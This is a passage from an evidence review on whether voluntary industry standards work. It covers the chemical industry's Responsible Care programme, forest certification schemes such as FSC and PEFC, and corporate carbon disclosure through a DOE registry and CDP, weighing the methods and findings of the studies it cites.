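The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each company only with itself in other years. This removes any permanent difference between companies, such as a habit of careful reporting. But it also means that the estimate of the code's effect depends only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. The estimated gap widened at the company level, but its margin of error nearly tripled. At the plant level, the gap shrank by more than half. This version of the test is therefore too weak to show whether the code did harm.

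A second test also includes data from 1987 to 1989, before any member had adopted the code. It uses a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the change in members' rate of improvement after 1990 with the change among non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 12 percentage points and members' by about one. When King and Lenox analysed plants instead of companies, the increases were about 19 points for non-members and 11 for members. The gap between the two groups remained significant in both analyses with fixed effects.

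This is the strongest evidence against the code in King and Lenox's paper, but it has weaknesses. Three early years are too few to check whether the two groups had been following parallel trends. Those were also the first years of the inventory, when companies were still learning to fill in the forms. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have helped non-members improve by drawing public attention to them. If so, the code influenced both groups, and comparing them makes it look less effective than it was.

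Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. That figure alone does not show that Responsible Care worked, because most of the companies in the data were not members, and after 1990 non-members' emissions cuts sped up more than members' did.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that King and Lenox's main estimate does not correct for self-selection and that their fixed-effects estimate relies on too few plants. They also distrust the data on plant size, which King and Lenox partly reconstructed from a production ratio that each plant reports yearly. A plant whose output fell by 20% should enter 0.8, but it might enter 8 or 80 by mistake.

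Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own study uses instrumental variables. A company decides whether to join for all its plants at once, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do part of the work. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership. This doesn't work for companies with a single plant, so for the full sample they use other predictors, including whether the company belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

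The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across the sample, so an increase of that size would offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that companies do not transfer cleaner technology between plants. If Dow did, the pressure in New Jersey would directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, and the method would wrongly attribute that reduction to the code. This error would make the code look better than it is, so it cannot explain an estimate of harm. The use of earlier association membership is harder to defend. Long-standing members may own older plants that are difficult to clean up, and the method would then wrongly attribute the effect of the plants' age to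 the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reduce this risk by adjusting for each plant's past pollution, but they cannot rule it out.

Neither study supports the claim that members cut pollution faster than others. It is less certain that joining made them worse. Lenox's comparison of membership to insurance gives one reason it might have, and later work on government inspections adds some support. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned visits from federal workplace safety inspectors, and possibly more lenient ones. Unlike other inspections, planned visits do not depend on how a plant is performing at the time, so a company could benefit from membership without improving.

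### Accidents at members' plants

The code covered more than pollution, and the industry wrote it after an accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. But members may run more hazardous plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrumental variable, this time the share of a company's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to control these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them gave up little by promising to cut pollution, and could gain publicity by joining. With this correction, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99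 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The model implies that, without the code, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. For accidents involving process failures or breaches of safety rules related to the code, it predicts a higher rate, 6.70, which is impossible because the total includes these accidents. The main estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant.

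The instrument is also open to doubt, because a company that rebuilds a process to capture fumes may end up with newer and safer equipment. The code would then get credit for safety gains that came from the air pollution law. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that controlling air pollutants and preventing accidents are separate jobs. Companies capture or burn fumes before they leave the plant, whereas safety depends on things like machine guards and pressure control. Two agencies also regulate them separately.

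Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gave a much smaller benefit, 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching at least avoids the doubtful instrument. The estimated savings are still about $180 million a year, counting only property damage.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by the costs and financial benefits of reducing each. An accident destroys equipment and exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers also want to avoid being hurt. Managers can often reduce the risk by paying more attention to it, and having to produce a report that the chief executive signs may give them a reason to do so. A large cut in pollution usually requires the company to redesign a process or buy treatment equipment, and it may earn nothing back if the law does not restrict the chemical. This would make Responsible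 Care most useful where companies already had a good reason to act and needed a reminder. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one favourable study of accidents, with imprecise estimates.

### The addition of outside auditors

King and Lenox suggested that "informed outsiders" would have to check members' performance and penalise those that fell short. Potoski and Prakash also suspected that the lack of outside audits weakened the code. The association later made a change that tested part of this idea.

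By 2002 the code was losing its purpose, because a company could meet most of it by obeying the law. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report, in an early draft of their study of the change, that laws and regulations then covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. Since 1996 members had been able to request a voluntary review by their peers, but it did not examine a plant's emissions.

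The association replaced the old codes with a single management system, in which a company plans its environmental and safety work, carries it out, checks the results and makes adjustments. Certification by independent auditors became compulsory in 2005. The auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and had to renew the certificate every three years. Companies could choose a version that combined the new system with ISO 14001.

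The association imposed audits on all its members at about the same time, and a company could avoid them only by leaving. Self-selection is therefore less of a problem than with most voluntary standards, which gives researchers a better test.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' plants before and after the change to third-party certification with emissions from other chemical plants. Their data cover 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect of certification, and the result held in several models, including some with instrumental variables.

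The change had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) tested this in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, which covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies over the same years.

The audits may still have had some effect. Accidents are rare, so year-to-year variation could hide even a useful reduction. The two studies also share two authors and cover the same period, so they are less independent than studies by separate teams would be. They estimate what auditors added to an existing programme, so they do not contradict the earlier finding that the programme itself may have prevented accidents. But if outside certification was what the programme lacked, emissions should have fallen clearly once it was added, and they did not.

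The most likely reason is that the auditors were checking for a management system. The standard requires a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but it sets no limit on emissions. An honest auditor will certify a plant that aims to cut its solvent emissions by 1% a year, assigns a manager, holds quarterly reviews and records the results. Another plant that cut its emissions in half but kept poorer records could have trouble with the same auditor. Bromley and Powell call this means–ends decoupling.

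The system also adopted only half of what King and Lenox had recommended. It brought in outside auditors, but they had no grounds to fail a plant for polluting too much, because the standard set no emission level. The null results are therefore evidence against audits of management systems, but they don't show what would happen if auditors could penalise companies for poor performance. Some auditors may also have been lenient towards the companies that paid them, a problem that forest certification illustrates better.

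Studies of ISO 14001, on which the association modelled its certification, disagree about whether certification is linked to lower emissions. According to Vidovic and colleagues, Michael Toffel found in 2006 that certified plants reduced their emissions more than others, while King and others found in 2005 that certification showed that a company had a management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001, so Toffel's result is more likely to be biased by self-selection than the studies of Responsible Care's 2005 change.

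### How accurate is the inventory?

All the pollution studies rely on figures that companies report about themselves. According to the EPA, the federal environmental agency that runs the inventory, the law requires plants to report the quantities they release but does not require them to measure these. Many plants estimate them. A plant can therefore report lower emissions simply because it changed how it calculates them.

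De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported emissions with the concentrations that government monitors measured in the air. When reported emissions fell sharply, measured concentrations did not always fall similarly. Some mismatch is expected because monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and other plants, but the comparison gives reason to doubt the largest reported reductions.

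They also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, which says that in many kinds of data about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting these emissions accurately.

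The digit test cannot show whether the reported figures were too low or too high. It can also miss systematic understatement, because numbers that follow Benford's law still follow it if every company halves them. Reporting may have improved since then, at least for lead, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) concluded from the same kind of test in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. Some errors also make industry look worse. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, sent a reporter to investigate the inventory's alarming emissions figures for Portland and found that they were wrong and the danger did not exist.

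A plant can also lower its reported emissions without making a false statement. EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) sets out the rules, which exempt a plant from reporting a chemical if it makes or processes no more than 25,000 pounds a year and uses no more than 10,000 pounds a year in other ways. If a plant that used 10,400 pounds of a solvent and released 2,000 trimmed its use to 9,900 pounds, its reported releases would fall to zero while its real releases would hardly change.

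Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate how much reporting thresholds distort measured releases. Massachusetts also requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use and asks those that stop reporting a chemical to explain why, so Bennear could identify plants that had dropped below the threshold but still used the chemical. Up to 40% of the fall in reported releases may have come from plants that no longer had to report. When she ranked plants by their releases and divided them into four equal groups, ignoring the thresholds put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper limits from a single state with its own reporting rules.

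These errors undermine the headline fall of nearly 50% more than they undermine the comparison between members and non-members. Exaggerated progress cancels out when a researcher subtracts one group's change from the other's, unless one group exaggerates more. Non-members tend to be smaller companies, so more of their plants may sit close to the thresholds and drop out of the data. That would overstate non-members' progress and make Responsible Care look less effective than it was. But members had made a public promise and had more reason to choose a flattering method of estimation. None of these studies measured whether one group exaggerated more than the other.

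### The association's current figures

The American Chemistry Council reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that since 2017 its members have cut their greenhouse gas intensity by 14%, energy intensity by 5% and sulphur oxide intensity by 39%. Nitrogen oxide intensity fell by 15% and hazardous air pollutants by 6%. Nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

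Most of these measure intensity, or emissions per unit of output. If output grew by 20% while greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14%, total emissions would rise by about 3% (1.20 × 0.86 = 1.03). Intensity helps readers judge whether a company has become more efficient, but they also need total emissions, because people who live near a plant are exposed to the total.

The American Chemistry Council also reports safety improvements among its members. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process accidents and a 26% fall in distribution incidents. Its *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that the employee injury and illness rate has fallen by more than 26% over the same period. The council describes its members as five times safer than manufacturing as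 a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall.

The last figure comes closest to a comparison with non-members, but the association has not matched members with similar companies, and members may already have been safer, or less safe, before they joined. The 2017 baseline is too late to settle this, because Responsible Care was almost thirty years old by then and outside certification was more than ten years old.

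Existing data would allow a proper comparison of members' and non-members' pollution. The inventory still exists, and in February 2026 the EPA (2026) added another of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS to it. The association knows which plants belong to its members and could publish their releases beside those of similar non-member plants. Instead, the American Chemistry Council's *Environmental, Health, Safety & Security* presents the long fall in the whole industry's releases as evidence of the industry's "dramatic improvement", without separating members from non-members.

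## Do outside auditors make a standard work? Forest certification

Responsible Care ran for more than fifteen years before it required outside audits, and those audits checked management systems rather than pollution. Forest certification has relied on outside auditors from the start, and some of its rules concern the forest itself, such as a ban on replacing natural forest with plantations. Satellites also record where trees disappear, so researchers can measure outcomes without relying on data from companies or auditors.

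### How a forest gets its certificate

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes a standard but leaves inspections to independent certifying bodies, which need accreditation. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) describe the procedure in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* Auditors compare the forest with the standard's criteria. Where it falls short, they issue corrective action requests, which list the changes the manager has to make to paperwork or to practices. A certificate lasts five years, and the auditors return every year. A company that is slow to correct a fault can lose its certificate.

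Auditors use corrective action requests to tell companies what to change, and researchers disagree about how substantial these requests are. Blackman and other colleagues analysed more than 1,000 requests for 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor points of procedure, and more dealt with social, economic and legal matters than with the state of the forest. Newsom and Hewitt read the requests for 129 forests in 21 countries and found that most called for substantial changes on the ground. Requests are process indicators, and a short list may mean either that the forest was already well run or that the auditor was lenient.

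FSC's main rival is the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which covers more forest. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025) describe how the two differ in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*. Environmental groups founded FSC after governments failed to agree on a treaty against deforestation. FSC's members sit in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Its 10 principles and 57 criteria apply everywhere as a minimum. They are performance criteria, meaning they concern results in the forest, such as the protection of threatened species.

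European forestry associations founded PEFC in 1999 as a more flexible alternative to FSC. It endorses national systems that meet its benchmark, so the rules vary between countries and may require little more than the local industry already does. Both schemes rely on outside auditors, but FSC has stricter rules on their independence.

In 2019 FSC covered about 5% of the world's forest and PEFC 7.9%, with some forest certified under both. Forest certification began in response to alarm about tropical deforestation, but about 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America.

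### Where certification slowed forest loss

Chile offers the most informative comparison because three private programmes there tried, at about the same time, to stop companies from replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. This practice was the main cause of Chile's natural forest loss by the end of the 20th century. Some companies joined FSC. The forestry trade association and several semi-public agencies developed a national standard called CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. Environmental groups campaigned against the two largest companies, which in 2003 signed the Joint Solutions Project, an agreement not to clear natural forest on their land. All three programmes banned conversion to plantations and provided for third-party monitoring.

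Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, matched participating properties with similar properties of other forestry companies and compared how conversion changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. They estimate that the three programmes together reduced the yearly rate of conversion by 2–23%. (Dröge and colleagues cite the result as a 13% reduction due to FSC, but the range covers all three programmes.)

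On properties with only FSC certification, the rate fell by 0.87 percentage points, plus or minus 0.37. That is a large effect, since the average property in the study converted a little over 2% of its natural forest a year. The Joint Solutions Project alone reduced the rate by about 0.5 points. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect.

CERTFOR had outside auditors and a ban on conversion, so those two features cannot explain FSC's better result. FSC also penalised past clearing by refusing to certify plantations on land that was still natural forest in 1994, and environmental groups had helped write its rules. Heilmayr and Lambin suspect that this collaboration mattered, but they do not claim to have shown it because they had only three programmes to compare. Self-selection may also have contributed, since the companies that chose FSC had been clearing less before they joined and may already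 have been on a different trend.

All the programmes promised to end conversion altogether, but none did. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the programmes saved 3,820 hectares of natural forest, while between 1986 and 2011 companies converted 124,000 hectares on the properties studied. The shortfall is partly because the later study period began before the programmes did.

The Indonesian evidence is also favourable but more limited. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared villages in Indonesian Borneo that overlapped with FSC-certified logging concessions (areas a company has a long-term right to log) with similar villages in uncertified concessions. Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points but increased perforation, the area of small openings inside the forest,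 by 4 square kilometres on average. Villages in certified concessions also reported less air pollution and fewer respiratory infections.

But only four concessions had certificates, and most of those dated from 2006, so the villages had about two years to benefit. Studying many villages only partly makes up for having so few companies. If one of the four was unusually well run for some other reason, the benefits to every village on its land would look like effects of certification.

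*Inviting oversight* (Rana and Sills, 2024) followed forests in two states of the Brazilian Amazon from 2001 to 2019. It compared certified land with uncertified land that the law also designated for sustainable management. According to FSC, which welcomed the results, the two groups were similar in features such as distance from roads, sawmills and cities. Certified land was less likely to lose its forest, although the result did not hold equally well in every region. Rana and Sills argue that certification helps most where deforestation pressure is high and government is weak. Logging there opens the forest to farmers, and a company that expects an auditor has a reason to keep them out.

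Their earlier paper, *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests* (Rana and Sills, 2017), was less encouraging. It compared each of ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of uncertified forests that had followed a similar path before certification. Most estimates pointed to less deforestation after certification, but few differed significantly from zero.

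In Brazil, Rana and Sills also separated small clearings, which loggers tend to make, from large ones, which are more likely to be new farmland. Certification consistently reduced the small clearings but had no consistent effect on the large ones. This makes sense if a company can control its own logging better than it can stop its neighbours from clearing land for farms.

### Where it made little difference

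Blackman and colleagues found no effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico. They followed 64 certified forests from 2001 to 2012 and compared them with similar forests that had logging permits but no certificate. They also compared each certified forest with itself in years when it had no certificate. They found no effect during the first five-year certificate or later, or in the two years before certification, when managers might have been preparing for the audit.

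One reason may be that early promoters of certification in Mexico sought out forests that were already well managed. The study also measured clearing across whole properties, while some certificates covered only part of a property, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

Villalobos and colleagues, cited by Dröge and colleagues, matched certified with uncertified forests in Sweden and found that neither FSC nor PEFC reduced forest degradation. In another Swedish study, cited by Blackman and colleagues, Nordén and others found that neither scheme reduced breaches of the rules that protect areas of high conservation value. In Russia, Blumröder and colleagues found that companies cut as much timber in certified forests as in uncertified ones and made large clear-cuts just as often.

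Certification had close to zero measured effect on forest loss in Cameroon and Peru. *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, and protected areas on forest loss* (Panlasigui, Rico-Straffon and colleagues, 2018) found that certification in Cameroon reduced forest loss by 0.03% in one of four regions. An early version of the Peruvian research found a reduction of 0.1% in one of three regions. *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used better methods and data covering a longer period, found that certified concessions lost no less forest than uncertified ones.

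### What certification adds to the law

In the Congo Basin, the law already requires much of what certification requires. A logging company must draw up a management plan that divides its concession into areas to log in turn, sets some land aside and controls access. The government then approves the plan or sends it back. Companies are supposed to finish the plan within three years of receiving a concession, but approval took about nine years on average, and only 5% of concessions met the deadline. Because of the delays, researchers could compare concessions with and without approved plans.

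Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020) studied concessions in four countries in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*. Between 2000 and 2010, concessions with plans approved by 2005 lost 681 fewer hectares of forest (74% less) than similar concessions without a plan, which lost 921 on average. Plans approved after 2005 had no significant effect, probably because they had too little time to work. The benefit was concentrated near settlements, main roads and earlier clearings, which is consistent with companies closing old logging roads and rotating their cutting.

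The 25 FSC-certified concessions lost on average 514 fewer hectares of forest than similar concessions without a plan, which lost 1,107. This reduction of nearly half was significant only at the 10% level.

However, all 25 certified concessions also had an approved plan. When Tritsch and colleagues compared them with concessions that had a plan but no certificate, they found no significant difference. This doesn't support the idea that auditors made the legal plans work, though with so few certified concessions and at most five years of certification, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

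The 74% figure is also uncertain because companies chose when to submit their plans, and those that submitted early may have been more careful anyway. When Tritsch and colleagues accounted for how much forest each group had lost in the 1990s, the estimated benefit of the early plans was no longer statistically significant.

### Wildlife in certified forests

Logging roads let hunters into places they could not reach before, so a forest can lose its animals even if its trees remain. Satellites do not detect this loss. FSC-certified companies in central Africa have to close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other meat to eat and send out patrols.

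In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues tested whether certification protects wildlife. They paired seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest similar uncertified ones and set up 474 camera traps, which took almost 1.3 million photographs. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kg and 2.5 for forest elephants, but there was no difference for animals under 10 kg. The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in certified concessions.

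Hunting explains this pattern well, since hunters prefer large animals and large animals breed slowly. But Zwerts and colleagues surveyed each pair only once, after certification. The certified companies may already have controlled hunting, or held concessions with more elephants, before they sought a certificate. The two concessions in each pair were similar in elevation and in distance from roads, rivers, villages and protected areas, but the researchers could not match the companies' attitudes. One certified company also refused them access. Still, the differences are large and appear in every pair for the heavier animals, so certification probably contributed to them.

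### The comparison between countries

Dröge and colleagues asked whether countries with more certified forest lose less forest overall. They used yearly data from 2005 to 2019 and adjusted for income, population, corruption and the economic importance of farming and forestry. Their models allowed for both straight-line and curved relationships. Two models covered 122 countries and a third covered 113.

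None of the models showed that certification reduced forest loss. In the model of total loss, countries with more PEFC-certified forest lost slightly more trees. In the model of loss from forestry, this was true of both PEFC and FSC. In these cases, a 10% rise in certified area went with an increase in loss of less than 0.01%. The model of net change over twenty years showed no association. FSC did no better than PEFC, despite its stricter rules.

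National forest-loss totals are a poor way to test whether certification works. Suppose a country loses 1% of its forest a year, 5% of the forest is certified, and certification halves the loss there. The national rate falls only from 1% to 0.975%, and one bad fire season would hide that change. Tree cover is also a poor measure for working forests, because a company that harvests and replants as the standard allows still appears to lose trees.

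The source of the data matters too. Two earlier comparisons between countries found that FSC certification was associated with less deforestation or more forest. Both relied on figures that governments report to the United Nations, in which logged land counts as forest as long as it remains set aside for forestry. Dröge and colleagues used satellite images, which show tree loss. The satellite data are more independent, but the official figures better fit the usual meaning of deforestation, a permanent change of land use.

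### Why the results differ

Certification can do little to reduce deforestation where logging companies clear little forest even without it. The Chilean companies were converting more than 2% of their natural forest every year, while Gabon lost 0.22% of its forest in the decade from 2000 to 2010. Panlasigui and colleagues found little forest loss in Cameroon under any of the arrangements they compared. *When do extraction rights help forests?* reports that even uncertified logging concessions in Peru did not, on average, increase deforestation.

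Certification could help most in tropical countries with rapid deforestation and weak enforcement, but few companies there join because it is expensive and they get little government support. Joining is easier for companies in Europe and North America, where laws already prevent most permanent clearing. Self-selection occurs between countries as well as between companies, so the total certified area is a poor measure of how much forest is protected because of certification.

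Whether certification appears to work also depends on which outcome is measured. In central Africa, certification had no detectable effect on tree cover beyond that of the legal plans, but certified concessions had far more large mammals. An evaluator who looked only at satellite images would have missed the difference in mammals, which is the most impressive result in the field. An evaluator who looked only at paperwork could have made the opposite mistake in Russia, where certified forests had their paperwork in order but had as many large clear-cuts as neighbouring forests.

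### Who pays the auditor

A forestry company normally chooses its certifying body and pays for the audit, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to a more lenient competitor. Suppose a certifying body has 50 clients, each worth $100,000 over the life of a certificate. If it refuses one, it loses $100,000. If it certifies a forest that doesn't meet the standard and the accreditor finds out, it may lose all 50, worth $5 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 2%.

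Real auditors also care about their reputation and professional standards, and environmental groups watch some forests closely. But none of these forest studies varied who chose or paid the auditor, so they cannot show how much the conflict of interest matters. FSC's stricter rules on independence may help explain why it outperformed CERTFOR in Chile, but its other rules may also have contributed.

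The best evidence comes from a randomised trial outside forestry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required certain factories to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. They chose each factory's auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and a second team re-measured some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

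Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, like the ambulance response times that English managers had "corrected". Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, so honest audits changed conduct as well as reports.

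The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the fee or the re-measurement mattered most. Its audits were also compulsory, and the factories had a regulator to fear once the readings were accurate, whereas a forestry company that dislikes its new auditor can give up its certificate. At least 100 Mexican forests had obtained FSC certificates since 1996, but only 48 certificates were active by 2015. Independent auditors might therefore drive out the companies that most need them, although the label would then mean more.

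The evidence from forest certification does not show that an outside auditor is enough to make a standard work. CERTFOR had auditors and a clear rule against conversion but no measurable effect, and the chemical industry's audits from 2005 did not visibly reduce emissions either. FSC's successes show that an audited voluntary standard can change conduct where companies would otherwise do serious damage, but they do not show how much of the change is due to the audit.

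Researchers could answer much of this with better data. Precise maps of certified forests would let them match each forest with similar land nearby and follow both for years, but neither FSC nor PEFC gave Dröge and colleagues such maps. Camera surveys before certification would show whether the elephants were already there. To isolate the auditor's effect, FSC could randomly assign certifying bodies to some of the forests due for renewal, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to re-inspect a sample.

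## Does publishing emissions lower them? Voluntary and compulsory carbon disclosure

Chemical companies in Responsible Care had to adopt management practices, and certified forests have to meet a standard. With carbon disclosure, a company only publishes its emissions. The figure is an outcome indicator, but the company does not promise to lower it. If disclosure reduces emissions, it does so because managers, investors or governments react to the figure.

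### What companies publish

Companies usually sort their emissions into three scopes. Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources that a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 as emissions from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain. For a bakery, the gas burned in its ovens counts as Scope 1, the fuel that a power station burns to supply its electricity as Scope 2, and the fertiliser on its suppliers' wheat fields as Scope 3. Scope 3 is the largest part for most companies, but Scopes 1 and 2 are usually easier to measure and often easier to cut, according to Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*

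Companies report their absolute emissions, which are the total in tonnes, and their emissions intensity, which is often emissions per unit of revenue. Dividing by revenue makes it possible to compare a bakery with a bank, but revenue also changes with prices. If the bakery raises its prices by 10% and sells the same number of loaves, its intensity falls by about 9% even though its emissions have not changed.

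CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends large companies a yearly questionnaire on behalf of more than 500 institutional investors. It asks for Scope 1 and Scope 2 totals and for emissions per unit of revenue. It also asks whether a third party has checked the figures and what risks the company faces from climate change. A member of the company's executive committee must approve the answers. Grewal reports that 93% of the Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies, replied in 2019.

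CDP then scores the replies. Its older disclosure scores measured how well a company reported, so a company could score highly while its emissions rose. Since 2016 CDP has instead placed companies on four levels, called disclosure, awareness, management and leadership.

### Reductions on paper in an American registry

The clearest gap between reported and real reductions appears in a voluntary US government registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Congress called for the registry in 1992 and officials set it up in 1994, according to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006).

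Electric utilities also had to report their fuel use to a federal regulator. A power plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend largely on the amount and type of fuel it burns, so researchers could check the voluntary claims against compulsory records. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, found that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that emissions from utilities outside the registry fell. Kim and Lyon examined 550 reports covering eight years, and in 323 of them (59%) the company's emissions had increased, according to an early account of the research, the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007).

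The utilities could do this without lying, because the rules let them report on single projects instead of the whole company. Suppose a utility installs a better turbine at one plant and cuts emissions there by 200,000 tonnes a year. Demand for electricity grows, so its other plants emit 500,000 tonnes more. The utility can report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes, although its total emissions have risen by 300,000.

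The utility could also choose its baseline. The rules allowed any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical case. If the utility built a gas plant emitting 1 million tonnes a year and argued that it would otherwise have built a coal plant emitting 2 million, it could claim a reduction of 1 million tonnes even though its emissions had risen by 1 million.

The registry probably did not cause the rise in participants' emissions. Participants tended to be large utilities with spare capacity and growing demand, so their emissions would have grown anyway. Carbon intensity is a fairer test because it depends less on growth. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on it. For these utilities, the registry changed reporting but had little effect on conduct.

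Kim and Lyon's findings on which utilities joined the registry are less settled than their comparison of claims with fuel records. In 2007 they said participants were more likely to be in states with many environmental group members. But in the published paper, they found that pressure from such groups made a utility less likely to join, perhaps because the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006 and required participants to report reductions across the whole company. Kim and Lyon could not test the new rules because the data were not yet available.

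### Does answering CDP lower emissions?

CDP asks companies for their total emissions, so they cannot report only their best project. But evidence is mixed on whether reporting to CDP lowers emissions.

The largest study, Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal's *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, is also the most favourable. It followed more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. Companies were more likely to answer CDP if its investor signatories owned more of their shares, and disclosure was followed by lower emissions. This remained true when the researchers matched companies around the time of their first answer. After the biggest emitters disclosed, investors were more likely to raise environmental issues with them and held fewer of their shares.

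Cohen and her colleagues make a better case that investors cause companies to disclose emissions than that disclosure lowers them. They tested the first claim using changes in share ownership that had little to do with the company's own plans, but for the second they relied on methods such as matching, which cannot account for differences in managers' commitment. Selling shares is also a weak way to lower emissions, because another investor buys them. It works only if managers fear a lower share price enough to act.

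The results for American power plants were less encouraging. In *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, Matisoff (2011) compared companies that answered CDP's questionnaire with similar companies that did not. Participation was associated with lower carbon intensity at the plants, but not with any difference in their total emissions. Matisoff concludes that participation reflects changes in how managers handled carbon, which leaves open whether the questionnaire prompted those changes. Fuel is expensive, so a power company gains from burning less of it per unit of electricity whether or not it publishes the result.

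Outside checks seem to separate some serious disclosers from the rest. Hsueh (2022), in *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?*, studied large American companies in the S&P 500 and found evidence that total emissions rose at those that had adopted carbon management practices but not more advanced steps such as a third-party audit of their figures. In consumer industries, companies disclosed a great deal whatever their emissions, which Hsueh calls "cheap talk". In heavily emitting industries, companies that were already efficient used CDP to advertise it. This looks like self-selection, with auditors confirming which companies were already cleaner, and it doesn't show that an audit would make a dirty company improve.

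The most pessimistic finding comes from *Whether Voluntary GHG Disclosure Could Help Improve Subsequent GHG Performance* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used CDP data on 1,646 companies in 44 countries from 2009 to 2014. In developed economies, an improvement in a company's disclosure score was followed by worse emissions performance. There was no relationship in developing economies. One explanation is that companies expecting bad results disclose more to protect their reputation.

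The relationship may have a more innocent explanation, because the emissions data also came from CDP. A company that starts counting a subsidiary it used to leave out will improve its disclosure and report higher emissions. When the researchers used emissions figures from other public sources, the relationship disappeared everywhere. They take this as a sign that companies embellish the figures they publish elsewhere, but it could also mean that the original result depended on how companies filled in the CDP questionnaire.

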